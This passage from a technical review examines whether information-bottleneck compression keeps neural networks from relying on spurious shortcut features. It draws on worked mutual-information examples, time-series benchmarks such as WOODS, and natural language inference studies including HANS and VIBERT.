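Hidden gradients can't explain the improvement from 9.1% to 68.6% on AGNEWS against TextFooler, which never computes a gradient. But TextFooler uses the model's probabilities to choose which words to change, and a defence can make those probabilities less informative. If the classifier draws its code at random in use, the probabilities change from one query to the next, and the attack may pick the wrong words. If the probabilities are almost always close to 0 or 1, deleting a single word may barely change them, which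 makes it hard to identify the words that matter. TextFooler also changes words one at a time, so it can miss a combination that would work.

On AGNEWS, TextFooler made an average of 516 queries per text against the bottleneck model and 314 against plain BERT. The longer search may mean that the bottleneck model is more robust, but it could also mean that the model's probabilities guide the attack poorly.

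Two tests could help tell these apart. One is to average the probabilities over many random draws before ranking the words, as Popovic and colleagues did with gradients. The other is to find altered texts that cause errors in a similar model without the bottleneck, then try them on the model with the bottleneck. If many of them also cause errors there even though the direct attack failed, the direct attack's search was poor. Zhang and colleagues don't report either test, so their figures are best read as accuracy against four particular attacks.

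## When does compression keep a shortcut?

The television pictures and typing errors in those experiments carried little or no information about the right answer. A spurious feature does carry such information in the training data, and whether compression removes it depends on how much it adds to what the stable features already provide. An ideal compressed representation leaves it out if it adds nothing. Otherwise, leaving it out loses predictive information, and strong compression may remove the stable feature first. In practice, the outcome also depends on which feature is easier for the network to learn, which mutual information doesn't measure.

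### When the spurious feature adds nothing

Let C be the stable feature, S the spurious one and Y the target. Given C, S adds I(S;Y|C) bits of information about Y. If this is zero, C alone is sufficient for predicting Y, and a minimal sufficient representation keeps nothing about S beyond what C already implies.

Suppose a clinic lends out the heart monitors each evening and picks the type of watch by the wearer's pulse. On 90% of nights, wearers with a raised pulse get type A and those with a normal pulse get type B. The pulse matches the outcome on 80% of nights, as before, so the type of watch matches it on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of nights, which gives 0.17 bits about illness. But the clinic chose the watch using only the pulse, so the watch adds no information about illness once the pulse is known. Storing both takes 1.47 bits and storing the pulse alone takes 1 bit, and both give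 the model 0.28 bits about illness. Dropping the watch is therefore better at any β above zero. If the clinic later hands out watches at random, the compressed monitor will predict as well as it did before.

In the original example, the hospital and the office handed out watches according to who was ill, and the type of watch matches the outcome on 90% of nights. If the pulse and the watch err independently, the type of watch adds 0.36 bits of information about the outcome beyond what the pulse provides, and a sufficient representation has to keep it. Someone who knows only that the type of watch correlates with illness may be unable to tell the two situations apart.

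Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) introduced IB-ERM, which penalises the variance of a model's features, in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call stable features "fully informative" if, once these are known, the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label. Such features needn't be perfect predictors, because the definition allows random errors in the labels. For linear classifiers, they prove that choosing the one with the lowest-entropy output from among the most accurate removes the spurious features, while ordinary training can keep them. The proof assumes that the stable features take no new values after training, and that the spurious features are a linear function of the stable ones plus noise.

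### When the spurious feature adds something

Now let C match a yes-or-no label 75% of the time and S match it 85% of the time, independently given the label. Yes and no are equally common. h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is yes with probability p.

- S carries 1 − h(0.15) = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits about the label.
- C carries 1 − h(0.25) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.
- The two agree in 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5% of cases, so the pair has 1 + h(0.325) = 1.91 bits of entropy. Given the label, 0.81 + 0.61 = 1.42 bits of that remain. Together they therefore carry 1.91 − 1.42 = 0.49 bits about the label.

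So C adds only 0.10 bits to S, while S adds 0.30 bits to C. The table shows the bottleneck objective, β·I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), for representations that keep or drop whole features. Lower scores are better.

| Representation | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.2 | Score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and S | 1.91 | 0.49 | −0.39 | −0.11 | 0.47 |
| S alone | 1 | 0.39 | −0.34 | −0.19 | 0.11 |
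| C alone | 1 | 0.19 | −0.14 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping both features is best up to a β of about 0.11. Keeping only S is best from there to 0.39, and above that the best representation is empty. Keeping only C is never best, because C takes as many bits as S and predicts less.

If S later matches the label only 10% of the time, a predictor that relies on S alone will be right 10% of the time, while one that relies on C alone will still be right 75% of the time. Keeping both features doesn't help if the model still applies the rule it learned in training. S is right and C is wrong in 21.25% of training cases, and the reverse is true in 11.25%, so the best guess always follows S. C affects only the model's confidence, which is 94% when the features agree and 65% when they don't. A model with both features therefore also scores 85% in training and 10% after the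 change. Compression neither causes nor prevents this failure, but at a moderate β it removes C, which a better rule would need.

A code that can blend features, as the variational bottleneck can, doesn't drop C completely. Just before the code collapses, the best blend follows S about twice as strongly as C, and its most likely value still agrees with S in every case.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. The bottleneck alone fails to find a predictor that works in every environment if the stable features are only partially informative and the spurious ones correlate with the part of the target that the stable ones leave unexplained. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists the same situation, in which the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, among the reasons models learn shortcuts. This is probably common in sensor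 data, where the model often gets a poor measurement of the quantity of interest but an exact record of the device type or the hour of the day.

### When either feature would do

A different problem arises if C and S both match the label on every training example. Encoding either one takes one bit and gives one bit about the label, so both score β − 1 on the bottleneck objective, and no value of β favours the stable feature. The two encodings are identical on the training distribution because it contains no inputs where C and S disagree.

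Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that when the input determines the label, a copy of the label is an optimal representation for every β between 0 and 1. The objective doesn't depend on how the encoder produces that copy. They also point out that the input determines the label in any training set where each input occurs only once. This is true of most collections of long histories, because two wearers rarely produce the same night of readings. In such a set, even features that only identify the individual example can replace a stable feature.

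Their experiment with handwritten digits shows that the objective can control how much information the representation keeps without determining which distinctions it keeps. They squared the compression penalty, which makes it possible to choose how many bits to keep, and the network began to merge digits into groups. In one run, 1 and 7 each had their own group and the other eight digits shared a third. Other runs at the same β produced different groupings. Since the ten digits are about equally common, any division into groups of eight, one and one scores nearly the same on the objective.

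In theory, a few exceptions are enough to break the tie. If C always matches the label and S matches it 99% of the time, C carries 1 bit about the label and S carries 0.92, so C is the better choice at the same size. But the training set has to contain an exception, and a set of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing none.

Some evidence suggests that real networks rely on a shortcut when it predicts the label as well as the intended features do, and that they compress more when they rely on it. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones, with a small white patch in the corner of every even digit. An upper bound on I(X;Z) rose at first, then began to fall sharply at about the same point as the error on digits without patches began to grow. When the researchers put the patch on only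 some of the even digits, the bound settled at lower values for larger shares of patched digits. It also settled lower on photographs of faces where hair colour matched the label than on photographs without that correlation.

Their calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width, and they added no compression penalty. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low I(X;Z) as a sign of robustness. A network that recognises digits by their shape may retain a lot about how each one is drawn, while one that relies on a patch can ignore nearly everything else. A penalty on I(X;Z) could then favour the patch, even though an ideal encoder could reduce either solution to a single bit.

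### Which feature does the network learn first?

Mutual information measures how many bits a representation holds, regardless of how hard they were to compute. Whether one pixel is white and whether a photograph shows a truck are both yes-or-no facts, so storing either takes at most one bit. When the objective scores two features equally or almost equally, the training process determines which one the model keeps.

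In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature. Their simplest feature needs one piece, because positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples lie on the other. In a more complex feature, the labels alternate across five bands. Each feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

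To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across examples and measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the ranking to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249. The same happened in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a gated recurrent network, which is a sequence model. In another version, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

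In another experiment, the removal condition held, but the networks still relied on the simple feature. That feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while every complex one allowed 100%, so an ideal bottleneck would drop the simple feature. Networks of six sizes ignored the complex features and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data, although the same networks learned the complex features perfectly once the simple one was removed. In the main experiments, dropout, penalties on large weights and adversarial training didn't remove the preference for the simple feature. None of these is an information penalty, so the study doesn't show whether one would have worked.

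Simplicity is only one thing that makes a feature easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In their artificial data, the core feature matches the label 90% of the time. They made the other feature more available by multiplying it by a constant, which doesn't change its mutual information with any other variable. They then compared how much each network relied on that feature with how much the statistically best classifier did.

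When the shortcut was 64 times larger and had a match rate of 85%, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little bias. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives a consistent result. With ReLU units, the network favours the more available of two equally predictive features, but with linear units it doesn't. The size of an object in a picture has a similar effect. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognising birds against mismatched backgrounds.

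The strongest theoretical result so far is in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), which studies a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two entries, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry matches the label in all but a small fraction λ of examples. Training goes through three stages.

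1. In a very short first stage, each neuron's weight on the third entry takes the sign that helps prediction.
2. That weight then grows exponentially. The weights for the XOR grow at a similar rate, but from a much smaller initial push, because neither of its two entries is useful alone. For inputs with d entries, the push is smaller by a factor of about √d.
3. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently from the third entry. Those examples now produce very small updates, so the XOR weights stop growing.

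LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and zero on the others. This happens with about as much data as would be enough to learn the XOR if the third entry were uninformative. The XOR determines the label here, so the removal condition holds exactly, and a one-bit representation of the XOR would be ideal.

The proof requires λ to shrink as the inputs get longer, so it covers only nearly perfect shortcuts. In simulations with a weaker shortcut, some neurons eventually learned the XOR while others kept the shortcut, and the network could classify both groups correctly. More exceptions in the training data therefore help, but they don't remove the shortcut the network learned first.

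Ahuja and colleagues describe a label that depends on the XOR of two stable inputs, with some noise, and a spurious feature that predicts the label better than the XOR does. A bottleneck prefers the spurious feature only because it is more predictive. They argue instead that the bottleneck would exclude the stable inputs because the pair has more entropy than the spurious feature. That would be true if the representation had to store the two inputs separately, but it can store just their XOR, which takes one bit, no more than the spurious feature takes.

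*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a linear model can rely on a shortcut when a stable feature determines the label. Each example has 300 numbers. One is a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time, scaled up by a factor of ten. Another is the label itself, and the other 298 are random noise. With 1,000 training examples, the model reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

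The explanation lies in how training picks one solution among many that fit. On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent drifts towards the smallest weights that classify every example by a fixed margin. The shortcut is ten times larger than the stable feature, so it achieves the same margin with a tenth of the weight. It gets about 100 of the examples wrong, and the model corrects those by fitting their noise. (The data used by Hermann and colleagues contain no such noise, which may be why their linear models had little bias.)

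A penalty on the information in the model's yes-or-no answers can't rule out this shortcut, because on the training examples the model gives the same answers as a classifier that uses only the stable feature. Such a penalty also can't rule out the label-memorising encoder of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues.

A penalty on the variance of the continuous output, as in IB-ERM, could do better, because it responds to the size of the output as well as the answer. Ahuja and colleagues analyse a case with two features, where the stable one determines the label and the spurious one matches it 90% of the time. They prove that, at one setting, training with the penalty reduces the spurious weight to a thousandth of the stable weight, while ordinary training for the same time leaves it at 9% of the stable weight or more. So a penalty can change what a model learns during training as well as which solution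 is optimal. But the two features are equally simple and equally large, so the result doesn't show that a penalty can overcome a difference in availability.

### Two explanations for the same data

Even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would face a further problem, because quite different processes can produce the same training statistics. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of digits that have two features, shape and colour, using the same percentages as above. Two different processes both produce pooled training data in which both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape does in 11.25%, only colour does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%.

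In one example, shape is the stable feature. The label is generated from the shape and matches it 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is then generated from the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, an average of 85%.

In the other, colour is the stable feature. The label copies the colour 85% of the time in every environment. Shape copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another, which averages to 75%.

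A model should use shape in the first case and colour in the second. But I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) depend only on the pooled distribution and the encoder, so any given representation gets the same score in both cases. The same is true of any other penalty computed from that distribution alone. A method that relies on such scores therefore makes the same choice in both cases and is wrong in at least one. Lin and colleagues prove this more generally. For data from several unlabelled environments, one can always construct another process that produces the same distribution but has different stable features.

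They confirmed this by training models on both kinds of picture, the first of which is a standard benchmark. In each test set, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |

Ordinary training relied mostly on colour in both cases. EIIL first trains an ordinary model, assumes that this model has learned the spurious feature, and divides the data accordingly. That assumption is right only in the first case, where colour is the spurious feature. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, only one method did reasonably well in both cases, and it received the true environment labels.

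Such assumptions are legitimate. Someone who knows that shape defines a digit can build a method that discounts colour, but that knowledge comes from outside the data, and the compression penalty doesn't supply it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that a model's purpose affects which features are spurious. In photographs of birds, the background is spurious if the goal is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, but if the goal is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the birds' features are spurious.

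### Are real spurious features weak or redundant?

The best reply is that the difficult examples are unrepresentative. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people have fully informative stable features. Someone labelling a digit, for example, looks at its shape, not its colour. Once the shape is known, the colour adds no information about the label, as the removal condition requires. Exceptions would be rare, such as when an object is so blurred that the person guesses from the background.

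This is a good argument when the inputs are photographs, as long as the stable feature is visible and the training data contain enough exceptions to the shortcut to tell the two features apart. Even then, training may not find the stable feature. Puli and colleagues point to two well-known photo datasets, one of birds and one of celebrities' hair colour, where the stable feature determines the label but ordinary models do worse than chance when the shortcut reverses.

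The argument is much weaker for forecasting, where the target is a later event, not a label that someone assigned by looking at the input. A spurious feature can then easily carry information about the target that the stable features lack. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions models that predicted sheet metal quality from sensor data by relying on production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. If the force measurements didn't account for all the variation in quality, production speed could have added information about quality in the training data, and a sufficient representation would then have had to keep it.

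Spurious features may also be weak. If the strengths in the earlier example are reversed, so that C matches the label 85% of the time and S matches it 65%, S adds only 0.03 bits to C. Among representations that keep or drop whole features, C alone is then best for any β between about 0.035 and 0.39, so compression removes the spurious feature. This brings little benefit, because the best guess follows C whether or not the model keeps S. If S's correlation with the label changes, a model that keeps S is still 85% accurate, but its confidence becomes less reliable.

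Several weak features can do more harm. Suppose there are three, each matching the label 65% of the time, all independent given the label. When all three contradict C, they outweigh it. Using them raises training accuracy from 85% to 85.5%, but accuracy falls to 23% if each later matches only 10% of the time. A penalty applied to each feature separately, as in Drop-Bottleneck, can prevent this, because each weak feature adds so little information about the label. At β = 0.1, C alone is the best selection of whole features. But an encoder that can first combine all four features needs only one bit for the resulting prediction, which carries 0.40 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.39 for C. A penalty on total information limits how much the representation holds but not how many inputs the encoder uses, so it favors the fragile combination.

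In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue that efficient compression should favour stable features over shortcuts whose relation to the target keeps changing. They reason that a model relying on such a shortcut needs more and more bits to describe the exceptions. They accept that without such changes, compression "can generate compact fictions".

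The arithmetic supports them when the changes occur during training. Suppose C matches the label 75% of the time throughout, while S matches it 85% of the time in half the data and 10% in the other half. Over all the data, S matches in 47.5% of cases and carries about 0.002 bits, so even a small β removes it. This works only if the model can't tell the two halves apart. If the input includes a date or device number that identifies them, the model can learn to follow S in one half and predict the opposite in the other. S then carries 0.46 bits on average, more than twice as much as C, and compression will tend to keep it.

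## Does compression stop models from using shortcuts in benchmark tests?

So far, compression hasn't reliably stopped models from using shortcuts in benchmark tests. In time series with a planted shortcut that predicts better than the stable feature, a compressed model follows the shortcut almost as closely as an ordinary one. On real recordings from new people and devices, compression raises accuracy by about one percentage point on average. The most encouraging results come from language, where adding a bottleneck to BERT improved transfer to other datasets. However, several of those gains only bring the model up to the level it would reach by always giving the same answer.

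### Planted shortcuts in time series

In *WOODS*, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compared up to nine training methods on ten collections of time series whose test data differ from the training data. One method is IB-ERM, which three of the researchers had helped develop. In this comparison, it applies its variance penalty within each training environment.

Three of the datasets contain a planted shortcut. In Spurious-Fourier, each example is a half-second signal made of a slow wave (2 or 4 Hz) and a fast one (7 or 9 Hz). A recurrent network has to assign each signal to one of two classes. The fast wave is the stable feature and matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. The slow wave is the shortcut, and it matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A network that relies on the slow wave will score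 about 85% in training and 10% in the test.

Temporal Colored MNIST uses the same percentages but requires memory. Each example is a video of four handwritten digits. From the second digit on, the network must classify the sum of the current and previous digits as odd or even. This sum is the stable feature, and the colour of the digit is the shortcut. The strength of the shortcut varies between videos in one version and within each video in the other. In the latter, colour matches the label 90% of the time on the second digit, 80% on the third and 10% on the fourth, which serves as the test.

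The networks can learn the stable features. When the researchers removed the shortcuts and random label errors, ordinary training reached 100% on the waves and 98.8% on the digits. With the shortcuts in place, every method scored between 9% and 11% in the test environment.

The way the researchers chose models would be enough to cause this. For each method, they tried 20 random settings and kept the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. A model that relies on the fast wave scores 75% on that data, less than a model that relies on the slow wave. So even if a penalty had produced a good model, the researchers would have rejected it.

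Gagnon-Audet and colleagues therefore also chose models by their accuracy in the test environment, which isn't possible in practice but shows what each method can achieve. The table gives the results in percent, with standard errors over three repeats of the search. Unlike IB-ERM, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (VREx) compare the training environments with one another.

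| Method | Spurious-Fourier | Coloured digits, shortcut varies by video | Coloured digits, shortcut varies by frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.1 ± 2.0 | 30.3 ± 0.8 | 28.6 ± 2.4 |
| IB-ERM | 18.6 ± 4.0 | 28.1 ± 1.1 | 33.7 ± 6.5 |
| IRM | 58.8 ± 2.0 | 52.7 ± 0.6 | 50.6 ± 0.2 |
| VREx | 63.7 ± 0.7 | 49.7 ± 0.2 | 50.6 ± 0.6 |

IB-ERM beat ordinary training on Spurious-Fourier by about 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so the difference may be due to chance. On the first version of the digits, IB-ERM did slightly worse than ordinary training. All its scores are well below the 50% that a coin toss would give, even though the researchers used the test results to pick the best of 20 settings.

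IRM and VREx did much better, but on the digits they only matched random guessing. They may have stopped the network from using colour without getting it to use the sum. They clearly beat guessing only on Spurious-Fourier, where they still fell well short of 75%.

The search covered penalty weights from 0.001 to 1 for IB-ERM, so a stronger penalty might have changed the result. But even an ideal bottleneck would discard the stable feature first, because the shortcut predicts the label better.

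More varied training data helped more than any of the penalties. When the researchers added the third environment to the training data of Spurious-Fourier, the slow wave matched the label only 60% of the time overall, and ordinary training reached about 74% in all three environments. The exception was the version of the digits where the shortcut varies by frame. Accuracy on the fourth digit reached 90% there, although the sum alone allows only 75%, so the network must have learned to use the colour in reverse on that digit, presumably because it could count frames.

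### Small gains on real recordings

The other seven datasets contain real recordings with no planted shortcut. For five of them, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues left out each environment in turn, trained on the rest and chose models by accuracy on the training environments. The table shows percent accuracy on the left-out environment.

| Task | What is new in the test | Ordinary training | IB-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
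| Sleep stages (CAP) | recording machine | 62.8 ± 0.6 | 63.2 ± 0.8 |
| Sleep stages (SEDFx) | age group | 67.3 ± 0.8 | 69.5 ± 0.5 |
| Imagined movements (PCL) | research group | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 64.4 ± 0.3 |
| Sign language (LSA64) | signer | 53.4 ± 2.0 | 57.3 ± 1.9 |
| Physical activity (HHAR) | phone or watch | 84.4 ± 0.6 | 83.5 ± 0.7 |
| Average | | 66.4 | 67.6 |

IB-ERM had the best average of the nine methods, but its lead over ordinary training is less than twice the standard error, which is about 0.7 points if the errors are independent. The lead is also the largest of eight such comparisons, which makes a lucky result more likely. When the researchers used the test environment to choose among models, IB-ERM still came first, with 69.2% against 68.3%.

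Most of the lead comes from two datasets, sign language and sleep. The sign language result is very uncertain. The sleep result is firmer, because IB-ERM was ahead in all four age groups. But spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, did just as well on the sleep dataset (69.8%). The benefit may therefore come from keeping the network's values small, whether or not this discards information.

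One of the two remaining datasets is for forecasting Australian electricity demand. In the hardest of 13 periods of the year, the typical error was 394 for IB-ERM and 397 for ordinary training. The standard error for ordinary training was 9, so these results are not evidence of a difference.

Compression can do poorly on planted shortcuts and still bring small gains on real recordings because the two kinds of test involve different changes. The planted shortcuts predict better than the stable features in training, then reverse in the test. On the real recordings, including the test environment in the training data raised scores by only 5 to 12 points, except for sign language, where it raised them by 33. The models must therefore already rely mostly on features that carry over to new environments. The features left to remove are more likely to be weak or redundant cues and the peculiarities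 of individual people, which compression handles best. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has identified which features the networks used.

IRM and VREx, by contrast, did best on the planted shortcuts but averaged only 62.6% and 59.6% on the real recordings, below ordinary training. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. In *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration* (2026), IRM was less accurate than a baseline on sleep stages (70.9% against 73.5%) but more accurate on physical activity (90.8% against 83.5%). A good average over a few datasets is therefore weak evidence of how a method will handle a particular shortcut.

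Real recordings can contain strong shortcuts too. Hospital staff often measure patients more frequently when their condition gets worse, so the timing of the measurements helps predict who will die. But hospitals differ in how often they measure. *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could predict deaths in intensive care from the pattern of measurements, without their values, but was much less accurate in a different region.

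They also planted this kind of shortcut in movement data by giving each of six activities its own sampling pattern. The more reliably the pattern indicated the activity, the more often the model followed the pattern when the movements contradicted it. When the link was the same in all the training environments and reversed only in the test, existing methods for handling new environments improved little on ordinary training. One method Kim and colleagues name, GroupDRO, gives more weight to environments with large errors, so this isn't a direct test of compression. But a sufficient representation would have to keep any information about the activity that the sampling pattern supplies and the measured values don't.

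### Clues in sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI and MNLI, two large datasets for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

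The workers' habits left clues that *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) calls annotation artefacts. Words such as "nobody" and "never" suggest contradiction, while general words such as "animal" suggest entailment. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because their example of a neutral sentence about two running dogs is that some puppies are running to catch a stick.

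A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI it got about 53%. Gururangan and colleagues made "hard" sets from the test examples this classifier got wrong. One of the best models of the time scored 72.7% on the hard part of SNLI and 93.4% on the rest.

Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

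Another shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 training examples in MNLI that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the training examples it applies to.

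The HANS test contains 30,000 generated sentence pairs, half of which break this rule or a narrower version of it. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right when the rule gave the correct answer, but in most cases were right less than 10% of the time when it didn't. BERT got 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and the object.

### A bottleneck on BERT

In principle, a model that understands both sentences gains nothing from these clues, because the label depends on what the sentences mean. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore expected their bottleneck to remove the clues as redundant. They also supposed that a model would need many superficial clues to predict as well as it could from a few features of meaning, so the clues would take more bits to store.

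Either argument can fail. A model trained on little data captures the meaning of the sentences imperfectly, so word overlap can add information that the model did not capture. An encoder can also combine many clues into a single prediction before the bottleneck, so using many clues need not take many bits.

Researchers trained BERT with and without the bottleneck on 6,000 examples from SNLI. Across 15 test datasets, the compressed model, called VIBERT, did better than the uncompressed one on 13 and scored 5.51 points higher on average. With 6,000 training examples from MNLI instead, it again did better on 13, with an average gain of 3.83 points. Penalizing the weights for moving away from their pretrained values raised the average by only about one point in either case.

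HANS isn't among the 15 datasets, so the results don't show whether compression discourages the word-overlap rule. The 15 include the ordinary SNLI and MNLI test sets, so not all of them test the model on unfamiliar data.

The size of the gains is also hard to interpret. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) report the accuracy of always giving the most common label on several of these datasets. The table compares this with the accuracy of the models trained on SNLI, in percent.

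| Test dataset | BERT | VIBERT | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 50.2 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | 62.3 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | 42.0 | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| SICK | 48.5 | 54.7 | 56.9 |
| ADD-1 | 78.8 | 84.8 | 85.3 |
| FN+ | 50.8 | 53.4 | 57.5 |

(The test examples may differ slightly between the two studies, particularly for JOCI, which Poliak and colleagues divided at random.)

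VIBERT clearly beats the constant answer only on SciTail. On SPR, where VIBERT gained most, it only matches the constant answer. Compression may have taught the model something about inference that transfers between datasets, or it may have changed how often the model gives each label. Tuning on labelled examples from each test dataset could also have favoured settings that produce the right mix of labels. The results after training on MNLI are somewhat stronger, since VIBERT reached 69.2% on SICK, well above the constant answer.

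The hard sets provide a more direct test, because compression should help more on them than on the full test sets if it mainly removes annotation artefacts. After training on SNLI, compression improved accuracy by 2.6 points on the hard part of SNLI and 1.3 on the full set, and the gains were also larger on the hard parts of both MNLI test sets. After training on MNLI, the gains were slightly smaller on the hard sets than on the full sets in all three comparisons, possibly because MNLI has weaker artefacts to remove. These results have no error bars, and differences of about a point may be noise.

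### Are the clues gone from the representation?

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested whether the models' representations contained the clues. They froze the trained encoders, fed them only the hypotheses, and trained a new classifier to predict the label from the encoders' output. On held-out SNLI examples, this classifier was right 53.7% of the time with BERT's representation and 36.7% with VIBERT's. Guessing would give about 33%. On MNLI, the figures were 44.7% and 36.4%.

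This is good evidence that VIBERT's noisy code reveals little about the label from the hypothesis alone, but weaker evidence that compression removed the clues. The new classifier was trained on random samples of the code, whereas VIBERT predicts from the mean, where the clues might be readable again, like the digits pasted over photographs. A probe trained on the means would show whether they are.

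The encoder had also learned from sentence pairs, so a hypothesis alone is an unusual input. Its code might be uninformative for that reason, even if the model still uses negation as a clue when given both sentences.

### Gains that shrink with more data

On new examples from the training distribution, VIBERT's advantage over BERT shrinks as the training set grows. When the training set grew from 200 to 6,000 examples, the advantage fell from 2.7 points to 0.4 on SNLI, from 3.7 to 1.1 on MNLI, and from 4.1 to 0.2 on film reviews. On restaurant and business reviews, VIBERT went from 0.7 points ahead of BERT to 0.5 behind.

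One would expect this if compression mainly prevents a model from memorising coincidences, which become rarer in larger samples. A shortcut such as word overlap doesn't disappear with more data of the same kind. The transfer tests used only 6,000 training examples, so their gains may come partly from less memorising and partly from less reliance on shortcuts. Repeating the tests with all 393,000 MNLI training examples would help separate the two effects.

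It's also unclear how much of the transfer gain comes from the penalty. The extra layers alone provided much of the improvement on small tasks, but the researchers don't report how well a model with the layers and no penalty transfers to other datasets.

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Variational Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, place bottlenecks between the layers of BERT to remove clues such as "never had", which goes with positive restaurant reviews in the training data whatever the sentence is about. They report better robustness on five datasets. But the improvement isn't due to compression alone, because their method also trains the compressed network to separate different sentences and to produce representations close to those of an uncompressed network.

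### Narrow networks on HANS

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, used HANS to test whether a narrower network would learn more abstract rules. They trained on all of MNLI. In one design, BERT encoded the premise and the hypothesis separately, and a small classifier compared the two vectors. With the smaller of two encoders, this design scored at most 76.5% on MNLI and 51.3% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Each vector was an average over the words in a sentence, and averaging may preserve more information about which words occur than about who did what to whom. If so, compressing each sentence into one vector removed the stable feature and left the word-overlap shortcut.

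They also tried adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a network whose other weights stay fixed. The table shows percent accuracy on HANS. The RoBERTa model has the same basic design as BERT.

| Model | With adapters | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| BERT-large | 57.2 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 57.2 | 73.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.9 | 80.0 |

On MNLI, the two approaches differed by just over a point, so the adapters' weakness hardly showed in ordinary testing. Larger models did better on HANS with either approach, but only above a certain size. Four small versions of BERT, with 4 to 42 million parameters, all scored close to 50%.

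These results suggest that limiting a network's capacity isn't enough by itself to make it learn the right rule. They aren't evidence against an information penalty, because none of the designs had one. A narrow vector can still hold many bits, and an adapter limits how much training can change the network but doesn't limit how much information about the input reaches the prediction.

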